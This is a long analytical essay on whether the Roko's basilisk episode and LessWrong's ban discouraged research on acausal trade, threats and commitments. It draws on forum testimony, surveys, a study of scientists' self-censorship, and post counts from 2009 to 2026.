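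In many stories about acausal trade, two civilisations simulate each other, and each simulation contains another simulation. Critch answers that they could agree far more cheaply by reasoning about each other. One of his tools is Payor's lemma, a short result in the logic of provability. Let x be the statement that everyone follows some norm, and write □x for "x is provable". Suppose we can prove that the parties will follow the norm if they can prove that its being provable would make it true. In symbols, this is □(□x → x) → x. The argument then runs as follows:

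1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true as well, because its conclusion is true.
2. So if x is provable, "□x → x" is provable.
3. By our assumption about the parties, x then follows. We have therefore proved □x → x.
4. Since we have proved it, it is provable, and the same assumption now gives us x.

The parties follow the norm without having to simulate one another. Critch concludes that a civilisation should think less about bargaining with one partner and more about what a great many civilisations could accept. It could also refuse some kinds of trade. He expects the shared norms to include respect for boundaries, such as getting a civilisation's consent before invading its surroundings. Someone who takes this approach has little reason to dwell on one imaginary torturer.

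Critch's argument is reassuring about acausal reasoning in general, but it does not show that every threat fails. He accepts that civilisations can break norms, and he strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them. One commenter objected that more powerful civilisations have less to gain from cooperating. Critch also doesn't examine possible hazards one by one, so non-expert readers have to trust his overall judgement, much as readers in 2010 had to trust Yudkowsky's. Critch's readers can at least check the reasoning he published.

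*ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends open discussion of s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering). Some people worry that such discussion might give a superintelligence ideas, but the author argues that a superintelligence would have read the whole internet and would hardly need help to think of threatening what people care about, since drug cartels and authoritarian regimes already do this. The author also doubts that threats to torture simulated beings would work on most humans, and expects that a US president who received one would think the threatener was crazy and get back to work. The author adds that a small, closed circle of researchers is unlikely to solve such a complex problem.

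The point about giving a superintelligence ideas is convincing, but it doesn't address Bostrom's commitment hazard, in which the danger comes from what the victim knows. Roko's AI could easily have thought of the threat for itself, but the threat depended on humans thinking of it too. The example of the president is also limited, because the targets of future threats may be AIs that care a great deal about simulated beings.

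The objection to closed circles is stronger, and Crawford and colleagues give a real example from biology. In the early 1970s, a graduate student told other students that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. A scientist named Pollack then reminded her supervisor that the virus caused tumours in small animals and made human cells in culture look like tumour cells, a danger the laboratory had not fully thought through. Researchers who plan in a closed circle how a civilisation should answer threats could overlook something just as serious, and may never meet the person who would have noticed it.

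### Arguments for caution

Someone can accept that Roko's argument fails and that the general theory is safe to discuss, and still want restraint in publishing possible hazards. A commenter on *ASI Already Knows About Torture* pointed out that holding back a possible hazard is usually much easier than withdrawing it after publication. They recommended first discussing any doubts about a hazard privately with the people most worried about it.

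The commenter also worried about the unilateralist's curse. If several people know an idea and any one of them can publish it, the person who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. Suppose ten people know a hazardous idea, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently and act on their judgements, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Public debate may make this worse, because the most worried people can't give their best reasons without spreading the idea. The post's author replied that they had already spoken privately to several people and heard nothing that changed their mind.

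Information can also become dangerous after it is published. Crawford and colleagues point out that the smallpox genome wasn't particularly dangerous when scientists put it online, because nobody could yet print an organism from its sequence. DNA printing has since become cheap. Similarly, people today know too little about future AIs for acausal blackmail to work, but people with advanced AI advisers might know much more, and they will still have access to whatever we publish now.

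Another reason for restraint, unrelated to vengeful AIs, is that people who first encounter a bad version of an idea may later dismiss a better one. Crawford and colleagues call this idea inoculation. Roko's post may have had this effect on acausal reasoning. Anyone who wants governments or AI companies to take acausal commitments seriously should therefore avoid publishing lurid or half-finished arguments about them. But if careful writers also stay silent, people will encounter only the bad version.

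These are good reasons to withhold a working method of making threats or a story written to frighten people, but much weaker reasons to withhold general theory, ways of resisting threats, or refutations of arguments that are already famous. Silence also stops being easy to reverse once someone else is about to act. Developers may have to choose a decision procedure for an advanced AI before anyone has settled the theory, and they can use only what they know at the time. A closed group with a better theory could advise them privately, but it would have to persuade them without the outside criticism that might have shown whether the theory was right.

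## What participants and surveys say about self-censorship

A rule against dangerous ideas, or the prospect of ridicule, holds back research only if it deters someone who would otherwise have done it. The most direct evidence would be testimony from people who avoided the subject for either reason. Few people have said this about acausal reasoning, and most of the relevant statements describe an effect on someone else.

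### Two complaints about the ban

In December 2010, in the thread *Best career models for doing research?*, Yudkowsky asked a critic of the ban whether the critic's view depended on him and several other old members being really stupid about something obvious. The critic said no, and suspected that the two of them roughly agreed about how dangerous Roko's idea was but disagreed mainly about the harm done by censoring it. The critic thought this harm was huge, because the ban would make it much harder to persuade people outside SIAI's circle that Friendliness (Yudkowsky's word for the problem of giving an AI safe goals) was a serious scholarly field. Censorship, the critic wrote, "makes the field look like a joke and makes its leading scholar look ridiculous".

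The critic noted that most objectors to the ban came from outside the circle around Yudkowsky and SIAI, and took this as a sign that Yudkowsky's position was biasing his judgement. But this also means the critic was probably guessing how other outsiders would react. The critic named no scholar whom the ban had put off, and the ban was less than five months old at the time.

The critic's prediction was wrong for AI safety as a whole, which has grown enormously since 2010. It could still be right for acausal reasoning, the small part of AI safety that the joke is about. Another opponent of the ban thought that the odd idea had damaged LessWrong's reputation less than the site's leaders' belief that they could gain something by suppressing it. If so, a scholar could have avoided most of the embarrassment by working on acausal threats somewhere other than LessWrong.

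Another member, also writing while the ban was in force, worried more about its effect on the theorists. When someone jokingly asked why people kept alluding to the forbidden topic, the member replied that people wanted to discuss it openly but believed the moderators would remove their discussions. The member was reporting self-censorship on this topic only, and called discussion on LessWrong "free and fearless" in every other respect.

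To explain the theorists' behaviour, the member imagined a small group in the early 1970s who have just thought of molecular machines. Some want to tell the world because the machines might make everyone rich, while others want secrecy because the machines might destroy the world. The group can't ask a physicist whether such destructive machines are possible without revealing the idea, so those who want secrecy try to prevent public discussion until the group has worked out the theory. The member had read somewhere that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler kept quiet for several years out of similar fears, but didn't know whether this was true and presented the story as hypothetical. The story illustrates how secrecy could slow a field, but it isn't evidence that this has happened.

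On this account, LessWrong's theorists thought that they had to finish their decision theory to find out whether acausal blackmail works, and that they should keep the details out of public view until then. The member believed that the danger was an illusion, at least for humans, and that the theorists' caution was "actually retarding the development of the theory". If they stated in full what they feared, other people could show them why it was harmless. Their silence also delayed the theory, which in turn prolonged the silence.

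The member was describing the theorists from outside, but the description fits what two other people said. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not yet prove the case for ignoring blackmail, and Roko's former roommate mentioned private research. Neither Yudkowsky nor the roommate said that secrecy had slowed the work.

The two complaints imply different patterns over time. If the main problem was caution among the theorists, it should have eased after the ban lapsed and Yudkowsky explained himself. If the main problem was ridicule, it should have worsened after 2014, when the press took up the story.

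### What people said about themselves

The critic of December 2010 told Yudkowsky that, because he was the forum's leader, remarks that would seem glib from anyone else could feel like threats. His question had upset them so much that they had to step away from the computer, knowing they would be unable to admit it if they were wrong. The effect didn't last, since they came back and wrote one of the longest criticisms in the thread.

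Roko is the best-known person who stopped writing about the subject, and he had broader reasons. In the December comment that is almost certainly his, he wrote that he had spent five years learning that most people are selfish and irrational and "shoot the messenger". He thought that anyone who tries to improve the future bears the whole burden and almost certainly achieves nothing. He may have been alluding to his own treatment when he mentioned the messenger. The rest of the complaint is about the burden on altruists, which was the subject of the post he published the day before the basilisk post.

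In *Meta deletion policy*, the discussion of the rules Yudkowsky wrote around 2012, another member gave up arguing about moderation. This member concluded that the disagreement came from differences in values or personality that no argument could resolve, and wrote, "So I disagree but feel powerless to do anything about it." Someone who stops arguing about deletions can still work on decision theory. One reply suggested that administrators overestimate how much their policies change people's behaviour, as parents may overestimate the effect of their parenting. Critics of the ban could also overestimate its effect, and blame it for a silence that had other causes.

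The November 2014 thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment* contains something closer to an admission. A user called Punoxysm did not take elaborate reasoning based on timeless decision theory very seriously, "partially out of ironic detachment", and added that many people on the forum would say this was wrong. Punoxysm was therefore dismissing the theory partly for a reason unrelated to its merits, which is the effect ridicule is meant to have. But nothing in the comment suggests that Punoxysm would otherwise have researched it. The episode had the opposite effect on someone else in the thread, who had idealised Yudkowsky to an unhealthy degree and was grateful that the basilisk had shown he was human. This member could now, with some effort, disagree with him on specific points, and a theory benefits when people are willing to contradict its inventor.

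The clearest claim about the basilisk's effect comes from an anonymous respondent to the 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers. In answer to a question about what had been wrong with the site at its peak, the respondent wrote that a tendency to "hyperfocus on the ridiculousness of Roko's Basilisk" had stopped most people, inside and outside LessWrong, from thinking about more plausible ideas based on acausal trade. The respondent didn't say whether this had affected their own thinking.

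Few others seem to have agreed. The survey had 3,083 respondents, and its organiser sorted their written complaints about the site's philosophy into categories. The largest were narrow scholarship (20 answers), arrogance (16), too much theory (14) and lack of rigour (14). No category with ten or more answers was about the basilisk. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because someone could believe the basilisk had harmed research on acausal trade and still think arrogance was a worse problem.

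The same survey suggests another reason why people were quiet. Of 2,030 people who said how often they commented on LessWrong, 1,718 (85%) had not commented that year. When the organiser asked former users what would bring them back, they mostly wanted better content. A member who stopped posting about decision theory in those years may have done so because they left the site, as many others did.

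Rob Bensinger, who announced the end of the ban in October 2015, came closest to denying that the episode mattered. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, he treated the argument's influence over any community as part of a myth, and thought that not much had come of Roko's ideas. He was denying that people believed the argument, but people can avoid a subject without believing anything frightening about it. If little came of Roko's ideas, the reason could be that everyone saw they were wrong or that nobody was allowed to develop them.

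The Alignment Forum quotes the writer Gwern, who found it funny that everyone seemed to know exactly who was affected by the basilisk without knowing any such people. He meant people frightened by it, but his complaint applies equally to confident claims that it scared researchers away.

### Restraint after the ban

The best later example of deliberate restraint is *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, which the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote out of kindness. He says that about once a month a new user arrives frightened of the basilisk or something like it. Other members used to explain why there was nothing to fear, but the newcomers always thought of an exception nobody had covered. He came to think that many were caught in a loop of anxiety that more explanation would only feed, and advised them to find something else to think about.

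A commenter who takes acausal extortion seriously replied that fully understanding it would require solving hard philosophical problems. The commenter was unsure whether Raemon should mention this, and would point people towards work on those problems only if they seemed likely to contribute. Raemon answered that he had considered saying in the post that there are legitimate and interesting ways to improve our understanding of acausal trade, but had doubts because this was unlikely to help a frightened reader in the near term.

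Both of them hesitated to advertise the research, for different reasons. The commenter wanted to send only people who might contribute to it, while Raemon was concerned about readers' distress. They discussed this openly under the post. But if most newcomers who ask about acausal threats are frightened, moderators may get used to steering people away from the subject, and might give the same advice to someone with a talent for it. The basilisk would then still discourage research long after the ban ended, because it changed who asks about it.

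Posts on the subject still score poorly with members. *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, from April 2026, had a score of −8 when it appeared among the links to Raemon's post. Moderators left it up, and members may have voted it down because they thought it was badly argued. Raemon's post also scored low enough that he asked readers what was wrong with it. He wondered whether they disliked his assumption that worried people have an anxiety problem, or disagreed with his technical answers. Since one post defends the basilisk and the other reassures people about it, the low scores might mean that members are tired of the topic.

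Another commenter on Raemon's post argued that many questions would matter a great deal if anyone could make progress on them, but are not worth pursuing because "we do not have an attack". This reason for neglect has nothing to do with fear or embarrassment, and it fits the experience of Wei Dai, who thought about commitment races on and off from 2009 without getting far. Andrew Critch did see a problem with the subject's reputation, but he responded by publishing *Acausal normalcy*, which he wrote partly to dispel what he called ill-conceived myths about acausal trade.

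### Why academic philosophers were unconvinced

Wolfgang Schwarz, the decision theorist who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, does not sound dismissive or embarrassed when he mentions Yudkowsky. One would expect decision theorists to sound that way if ridicule kept outside scholars away. Schwarz calls many of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts gems and says he enjoyed Yudkowsky's latest book, but has always struggled with his writing on decision theory. He read the arguments closely enough to referee a paper on them, and he objects to the arguments themselves.

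Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who has worked on decision theory, said in an interview that it is unclear what the timeless, updateless and functional decision theories are supposed to be. In her view, their supporters have not written them up with the precision and rigour philosophers expect from work on the established theories. She could not tell whether they are a real competitor to those theories or intriguing ideas that might one day lead to one.

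This would explain why philosophers neglected the subject even if none of them had heard of the basilisk. It doesn't rule out an effect of ridicule, because the theories might have been written up more rigorously if more trained philosophers had joined in. But Schwarz and Greaves both discussed the theories publicly under their own names, and neither treated doing so as embarrassing.

### Weirdness points

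People can also keep quiet about acausal reasoning as a tactic. Peter Wildeford, then using the surname Hurford, made the best-known argument for doing so in *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely* (Wildeford, 2014), published six days after the xkcd strip appeared. Wildeford observes that people are less willing to consider an idea that sounds strange, even if there is overwhelming evidence for it. They also judge a person as a whole, so one strange belief makes the person's other beliefs look worse, and being normal in most respects makes a single strange belief easier to accept. Wildeford concludes that advocates should limit how many strange beliefs they voice and choose those that serve the most important causes.

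Readers pointed out that social psychologists already had a similar concept, idiosyncrasy credits. Wildeford admitted that the evidence was "not great" and suggested testing the idea with market research. The supply of points is also less fixed than the title implies. One commenter argued that Yudkowsky had earned extra points by writing a very popular Harry Potter fan fiction. In the 2016 survey, 542 people (26%) had found LessWrong through that story, more than through any other route.

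Ozy Frantz replies that looking odd attracts people who are open to unusual ideas. The strength of this reply depends on whether the same people object to each odd claim. Suppose 1,000 people are listening to someone who wants stricter control of AI, and each odd claim drives away half of the remaining listeners. After three such claims, 125 people are left. *The economy of weirdness* describes a case where the losses don't multiply. If you call for abolishing the minimum wage, some people will like you more and others less, but those who like you more will probably also welcome your other free-market policies. If the same half of the audience objects every time, 500 people remain after the third claim, and they may be keener than before.

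Frantz's reply is strongest when the aim is to recruit researchers, because a difficult theory needs only a few able people, even if hundreds of others walk away. Wildeford's argument fits an attempt to persuade a government, which has to satisfy many people who did not choose to listen. The basilisk could therefore have helped recruit people to work on acausal reasoning while also making them reluctant to mention such reasoning in advice to policymakers. But that reluctance could arise without the basilisk, because proposing a policy towards civilisations we will never meet would use up plenty of an advocate's weirdness points.

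The advice to save weirdness points can make people timid. A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk who posts as EmeryCooper came across this advice as a newcomer to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Cooper had long been afraid of being disliked for being odd, and had taken comfort in having goals that didn't depend on being liked. The advice took away that comfort because it implied that every odd thing Cooper did might harm the whole movement. Cooper became less confident and wrote that the advice "made me more afraid to do anything".

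Cooper's comment is first-hand evidence that worry about a movement's image can inhibit its members, and it comes from someone at an organisation that studies acausal cooperation. However, the comment is about personality and self-confidence, and doesn't mention the basilisk or any research topic. Cooper thinks the advice is probably useful to people in policy or very public roles, but is less sure that the community should have spread it so widely.

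### A survey of scientists after a political attack

The best figures on self-censorship come from a different field. In 2003 several members of the US Congress and a Christian lobbying group attacked grants from the National Institutes of Health, most of them for research on sexual behaviour, drug use and HIV. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later asked the scientists involved how they had reacted, and *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) draws on 30 interviews and 82 survey responses. *'Chilling Effect'* (Cox, 2008), an ABC News report on the results, says that Kempner approached 157 scientists and that 51% of the 112 who took part said they had censored themselves since the attack.

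Science Codex's *Scientists self-censor in response to political controversy* reports that the Institutes defended all the criticised studies in an internal review and continued to fund them. The scientists still removed sensitive words such as "AIDS", "homophobia" and "needle exchange" from their applications, and some stopped studying certain topics altogether. Kempner's slides, which COSSA (2015), an association of social science organisations, posted online, list condom use and childhood sexual abuse among those topics.

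Four scientists changed their careers, according to Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?*. One left academic research, one moved abroad and two took jobs with guaranteed salaries. One respondent told Kempner that the controversy "ended my research career". But Kempner also found that a political attack can motivate some researchers.

Forty-five of the 157 scientists did not take part. If none of them had censored themselves, the share of all 157 who had would be about 36%, and if all of them had, it would be about 65%. So self-censorship was common in this group whatever the missing answers were, if the scientists who took part described their own behaviour accurately. Kempner questioned only scientists whose grants had been attacked, so her figures don't measure how many others had toned down their applications, or how many would have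 done so without the attacks.

Kempner's results make it plausible that people held back from writing about acausal reasoning even where no moderator would have deleted their work. They also suggest a problem with judging the damage by counting publications. She could not easily tell whether the research had changed, because the scientists had removed the words she would have searched for. A researcher could likewise study threats and commitments between AIs without using the word "acausal", and a search for that word would miss the work.

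The comparison is weak in other respects. The scientists Kempner studied depended on the Institutes for money, and politicians were attacking their funding source. In 2010 hardly anyone earned a living from acausal decision theory, so people who wrote about it risked embarrassment or a deleted comment but seldom risked their income. Kempner's scientists were also established in their fields before the attack, whereas the claim about the basilisk largely concerns people who might never have started working on the subject.

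Even a low departure rate can matter in a small field. Four career changes among 112 people is a rate of about 3.6%. If ten people had been working seriously on acausal reasoning in 2010 and each had the same chance of leaving, there would have been about a 30% chance of at least one leaving. The field would most likely have lost nobody, but a single departure would have removed a tenth of its researchers.

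### People who left

Kempner could estimate how common self-censorship was because she started from a list of everyone whose grant had been attacked, including people who later left research. Nobody has such a list for the basilisk. The available statements come mostly from people who were still on LessWrong when they wrote them. If 20 people had considered working on acausal threats in 2010 and the episode drove away ten of them, a survey of the ten who stayed would find that it had deterred nobody.

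During the dispute of December 2010, one member warned that a leader who keeps arguing from his own authority causes "evaporative cooling" of the group's beliefs. The strongest dissenters leave first, just as the fastest molecules escape first from a hot liquid and leave it cooler, so the remaining members agree with one another more. If this happened on LessWrong, the people most likely to have objected to the caution around acausal reasoning would also be the least likely to appear in later threads and surveys.

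People who stayed but kept quiet out of caution may also be missing. Another member pointed out during the dispute that anyone who thinks it right to suppress a discussion must also think it wrong to take part in it or to offer certain kinds of evidence. A researcher who abandoned a project because it seemed dangerous would have the same reason not to describe it. Roko's remark that people were keeping knowledge to themselves may mean there were a few such researchers.

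Someone could still fill part of this gap by tracing the people who wrote about decision theory on LessWrong before July 2010 and asking those who stopped why. That list would include people who left the forum, as Kempner's included scientists who left research. It would miss anyone who had only read the posts and was thinking of joining in. Those who replied would also be explaining a decision they made up to sixteen years ago, and they would have heard the story of the basilisk many times since.

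## What was published on acausal reasoning, 2009 to 2026

Nobody knows what people would have written about acausal reasoning if Yudkowsky had left Roko's post alone, but we can compare the publication dates of work on general decision theory, acausal trade or cooperation, and acausal threats or commitments. Yudkowsky had told people not to think about blackmailers in detail, but he spoke well of beneficial trades and kept working on decision theory himself. If the episode discouraged research, then work on threats and commitments should have lagged behind the rest.

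### General decision theory

Dai published updateless decision theory in August 2009, almost a year before Roko's post, and Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory came out in 2010. Neither theory was mainly about threats. According to LessWrong, the problem behind the updateless theory is dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent's wishes conflict over time. Someone might find $100 in a week as good as $200 in two weeks, yet much prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. They will later want to break any plan they make now for next year.

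LessWrong's *Decision theory* page lists about 505 posts up to spring 2026, and the rate of posting did not drop after the ban. Members wrote 23 of the posts between March 2009, when the forum was new, and Roko's post, and 42 from then until the end of 2012, which is about 1.4 a month in both periods. The first listed post after Roko's, "AI cooperation in practice", appeared a week later and drew 166 comments. Its author, cousin_it, has two posts on the list from before the deletion and nine from the two years after it.

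The number of posts then fell to 11 in 2013, 4 in 2014, 5 in 2015 and 2 in 2016. The decline began a year before Slate and xkcd made fun of the basilisk in 2014, though ridicule may have contributed to it. Many members were also leaving LessWrong, and MIRI had opened a separate site for technical work, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. The recovery is harder to reconcile with ridicule, because the number of posts rose from 12 to 33 in 2018, when Musk, Grimes and *Silicon Valley* brought the basilisk to a mass audience. The rise was probably due to LessWrong's recent relaunch.

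Without yearly totals for all LessWrong posts, these figures can't show whether decision theory's share rose or fell. The recent figures also overstate the growth. The list has 67 posts for 2025, more than for any other year, but about a third of them have a score of 1, including one that promotes a "pre-prompt optimization system".

By 2015, MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein had written a technical report, "Toward Idealized Decision Theory". They argued that AI designers should not treat either causal decision theory or its main academic rival, evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, as the ideal. They recommended work on choosing whole policies instead of single acts, and on what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Yudkowsky and Soares built on both ideas in their 2017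 paper on functional decision theory, which they wrote for academic philosophers. A link to the paper on LessWrong that October drew one comment, compared with 156 on Yudkowsky's 2009 post about problems he couldn't solve in timeless decision theory.

Some philosophers published both on LessWrong and in journals. William MacAskill posted on LessWrong about Newcomb's problem in March 2013, during the ban, and posted a critique of functional decision theory there in 2019. The EA Forum's *Decision-theoretic uncertainty* page lists two of his articles in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one from 2016 and "The Evidentialist's Wager" from 2021, which he wrote with colleagues.

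The wager is for an altruist who doubts evidential decision theory but isn't sure it is wrong. Suppose she gives it a 10% chance and causal decision theory 90%. If the causal theory is right, defecting in some dilemma saves one extra life. If the evidential theory is right, cooperating is evidence that 1,000 similar agents elsewhere will cooperate too, which saves 1,000 lives. Cooperating is worth 100 lives in expectation and defecting 0.9. This argument, which appeared in a leading philosophy journal, is very close to the case for acausal cooperation.

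Schwarz discusses a 2021 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, which criticises causal decision theory. In one example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box you buy, you have a 25% chance of finding $3, so you lose 25 cents on average. But a causal decision theorist reasons that at least one box must contain money, since the seller can't have predicted that you would buy both. At least one box must therefore have an even or better chance of holding $3, which makes it seem a bargain at $1. Oesterheld had published his report on cooperation across the multiverse four years earlier, and evidently was still able to take part in academic debate.

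### Acausal trade and cooperation

LessWrong's members wrote much less about acausal trade, but the ban did not stop them. According to the EA Forum, Joshua Fox and others wrote the LessWrong Wiki's entry on it in March 2012. Below the current version of the entry, LessWrong lists 72 posts on the subject. Six were posted during the ban, including one from July 2011 that applied acausal trade to the AI-box experiment. The earliest post on the list is from April 2011, after the ban began, so the list can't show whether the ban interrupted earlier discussion.

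Stuart Armstrong wrote ten of the first fifteen posts on the list. He had written about acausal blackmail before Roko did, so he knew how notorious the subject had become, but he was apparently still willing to write about acausal trade in public. Eight of his posts form a series from May and June 2017, and none of those drew more than two comments.

That August the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, published Oesterheld's "Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making". It applied the reasoning about copies to distant civilisations. The link to it on LessWrong drew two comments. In 2023 Johannes Treutlein published a mathematical model of this kind of cooperation. He treated it as a bargaining problem in which the parties have to choose a compromise while uncertain about one another's values and circumstances.

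In his 2024 essay "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", Bostrom suggested that powerful beings elsewhere may already share norms, and that we may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms. His argument resembles Critch's case for norms that many civilisations could accept. Bostrom was one of the best-known writers on AI risk, and he published the essay under his own name.

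The list has 14 posts on acausal trade from 2022, 8 from 2023, 14 from 2024 and 10 from 2025, compared with 15 in total up to 2017. Not all recent writers think the subject is important. In October 2025, Jim Buhler argued that cooperation with distant civilisations should not change which causes altruists prioritise.

### Threats and commitments

Few LessWrong members analysed ordinary threats during the ban, which left a gap in the work on that subject. Armstrong's "The Blackmail Equation", published in March 2010, drew 87 comments. LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* page also lists his "Countess and Baron attempt to define blackmail, fail", from around 2013, which drew seven. In November 2013 a user called Manfred wrote about kidnapping and the game of Chicken. The 2013 posts show that members could still analyse ordinary threats during the ban.

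In April 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how someone could extort a learning system without announcing a threat, by harming it whenever it did the wrong thing until it learned to comply, though this still requires contact with the system. Kokotajlo's post on commitment races, published in August 2019, was the first on the acausal trade list to name commitments or threats in its title, nine years after Roko's post was deleted. It scored 178 points, more than any other post on the list except Critch's, so by then a serious treatment of the danger could be popular.

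Later writers tried to solve parts of the problem. In 2022 a user called Diffractor published a long mathematical post on "threat-resistant" bargaining, which aims for divisions that players can't improve for themselves by threatening one another. Others tried to keep the advantages of updateless commitment with fewer of its risks. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page explains that judging policies by one's initial beliefs works well if those beliefs gave the actual situation a high probability, but that in some senses an updateless agent never learns. If it badly underestimated some kind of threatener, it will keep the policy it chose because of that mistake. An open-minded agent may revise some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. Posts on this idea appeared in July 2023, August 2024 and November 2025.

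The table counts posts on the two longer lists, and shows how many have titles that mention blackmail, extortion, threats, commitment or a basilisk.

| Period | Decision theory posts | Of these, titles on threats or commitments | Acausal trade posts | Of these, titles on threats or commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before Roko's post | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roko's post to the October 2015 announcement | 62 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
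| Since then, to spring 2026 | 417 | 11 | 66 | 7 |

None of the 68 posts from the ban years has such a title. If members had written about threats as often as they did later, the two lists together would have had about two such titles from those years, with about a 10% chance of having none. That is suggestive, but the sample is small. The count also excludes Manfred's post, because the word in its title is "kidnapping", and Armstrong's on the Countess and the Baron, because it is on neither list.

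The gap also continued for about two and a half years after LessWrong announced the end of the ban. Members may still have been following Yudkowsky's advice, or ridicule may have deterred them instead. But they posted so little decision theory of any kind in 2016 and 2017 that a few more years without a post on threats would not have been surprising even without a deterrent.

Acausal trade also received slightly less attention during the ban, relative to decision theory. There was one post about it for every ten on decision theory, compared with one for every six afterwards. At the later ratio, there would have been about ten posts during the ban instead of six. But the later ratio isn't a measure of what would have happened without the basilisk, which may still have been discouraging people or may by then have attracted some to the subject.

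### Changes of vocabulary

A researcher who wanted to avoid association with the basilisk could have used one of several other terms for the same ideas instead of "acausal". Douglas Hofstadter had coined "superrationality" in the 1980s for the reasoning of players who expect others to think as they do. LessWrong's page on acausal trade describes his game in which twenty players, who can't communicate, may each ask for a billion dollars, which is paid only if exactly one of them asks. If they all reason alike, always asking gets them nothing, and their best rule is to ask with a probability of one in twenty. This gives about a 38% chance that exactly one will ask, and an average of nearly $19 million each. The philosopher Gary Drescher used "acausal subjunctive morality" for a related ethical theory in 2006.

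Oesterheld took up "superrationality" in 2017, and later writers mostly call the idea "evidential cooperation in large worlds". The new name marks a real difference from acausal trade, though it may also have been an attempt to sound respectable. In acausal trade, the parties may be unlike each other but must predict what the other will do. Evidential cooperation requires only that their decisions be correlated, so that one party's cooperation is evidence that the others will cooperate. No writer who adopted the term is known to have given the basilisk as a reason.

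The titles on the acausal trade list don't show that writers in general began avoiding the word "acausal" either. It appears in 12 of the 15 titles up to 2017 and 19 of the 57 since then, but most of that difference comes from Armstrong, who often used the word in his titles. Without his posts, the figures are 2 of 5 and 17 of 54, and five titles are too few to establish a trend. A search for "acausal" alone would miss more than half the titles on the list.

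*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* changed the theory's vocabulary in the hope of making its recommendations "much more palatable to people who find them absurd". It claimed little originality for the theory itself. Embarrassment about Roko's argument need not have been the motive for the new vocabulary, since many people find Newcomb's problem absurd before they have heard of any basilisk.

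### Tests of language models

Since 2022 some LessWrong members have put these problems to language models. In June 2025 a user called jackmastermind reported that every major model endorses taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In March 2026 Olivia Scharfman reported that the models take one box and also choose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, and evidential decision theory, as philosophers usually understand it, recommends not smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend both of the models' answers.

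The models were probably trained on a lot of text from LessWrong, so their answers may repeat its members' opinions. A model's answer to a famous puzzle is also weak evidence of how it would bargain. Tim Chan's August 2025 post on prediction in acausal games where the players' interests partly conflict is more relevant to commitments. In March 2026 another member wrote about the constitutions for a superintelligence that models produce if they accept evidential cooperation. These tests give researchers a practical reason they lacked in 2010 to study acausal reasoning, so the tests may attract people whom the older thought experiments did not.

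### Why so few people work on it

The literature is still small, and much of it consists of forum posts. The subject's difficulty explains a lot of this, and ambitious projects in the field can stall even when nobody has been frightened or embarrassed. In 2009 Yudkowsky listed problems he couldn't solve. In September 2023, fourteen years after proposing the updateless theory, Dai published a post titled "UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever". In 2024 Diffractor began a series on a revised version of Dai's theory and numbered the posts out of ten, but LessWrong's list has only the first five.

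The subject's difficulty also affects the quality of what is written about it. In March 2026 a commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* complained that almost all posts on the subject describe two parties who can model each other specifically. The commenter considered this misleading because a real acausal trader would know only what it could deduce about its partner from its picture of the wider universe. If the commenter is right, much of the literature deals with an easier problem than the one a civilisation would face. Freer discussion during the ban might have exposed the mistake sooner, but it was still common more than ten years after the ban ended.

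The field also had very few specialists, so one person's new job or change of interest can look like a trend. Armstrong wrote eight of the nine posts on the acausal trade list for 2017. Much of the longer work came from MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, small organisations that depend on donations. MIRI has kept most of its new research private since 2018, and the Center has turned to other priorities. Academic philosophers could have supplied more people, but many of them doubt that the theories from LessWrong are correct, or even clearly stated.

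These explanations account for the small literature on all three subjects, but they don't directly explain why work on threats lagged behind general decision theory, which is equally hard and had many of the same authors. The basilisk explains the lag, but so does the order in which the problems arise. A theorist needs an account of how agents predict one another and what counts as a fair bargain before working out how an agent should respond to a threat. Yudkowsky still lacked such an account in 2010. Theorists might therefore have turned to threats late even if Roko had never posted.

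### The missing comparison

Output on acausal decision theory did not fall in the two years after the episode, which is strong evidence that the episode did not drive people away from the subject as a whole. The dates are consistent with a narrower effect on work about threats, but they also fit other explanations. The deletion happened only once, on the forum where most of this work appeared, so there is no similar forum without the episode to compare it with.

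General decision theory can partly serve as such a comparison, because the same members wrote about it on the same forum. But it differs from the theory of threats in ways unrelated to Roko, since it is older, has a large academic literature, and offers beginners Newcomb's problem as a starting point. The ban may also have increased writing on decision theory, if people who would have studied threats wrote about safer problems instead.

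A better comparison would be another strange and difficult subject that LessWrong's members discussed without scandal, perhaps anthropic reasoning, the study of what we can infer from the fact that we exist as observers. If posts about it also stopped until 2018 and then increased, the basilisk would not be needed to explain the same pattern in posts about threats. If they continued steadily through the ban, the case for a chilling effect would be stronger. Either way, counting posts would miss private work like that of Roko's former roommate.

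## Lists of irreversible choices, and the episode's part in them

By 2020, writers listing irreversible choices could cite work on acausal commitments, including Oesterheld's report on cooperation across the multiverse and Kokotajlo's post on commitment races. The claim about the basilisk depends on writers having left the subject out anyway. Of five lists published between 2019 and 2025, two omit it, two include it by name, and one includes it in a footnote.

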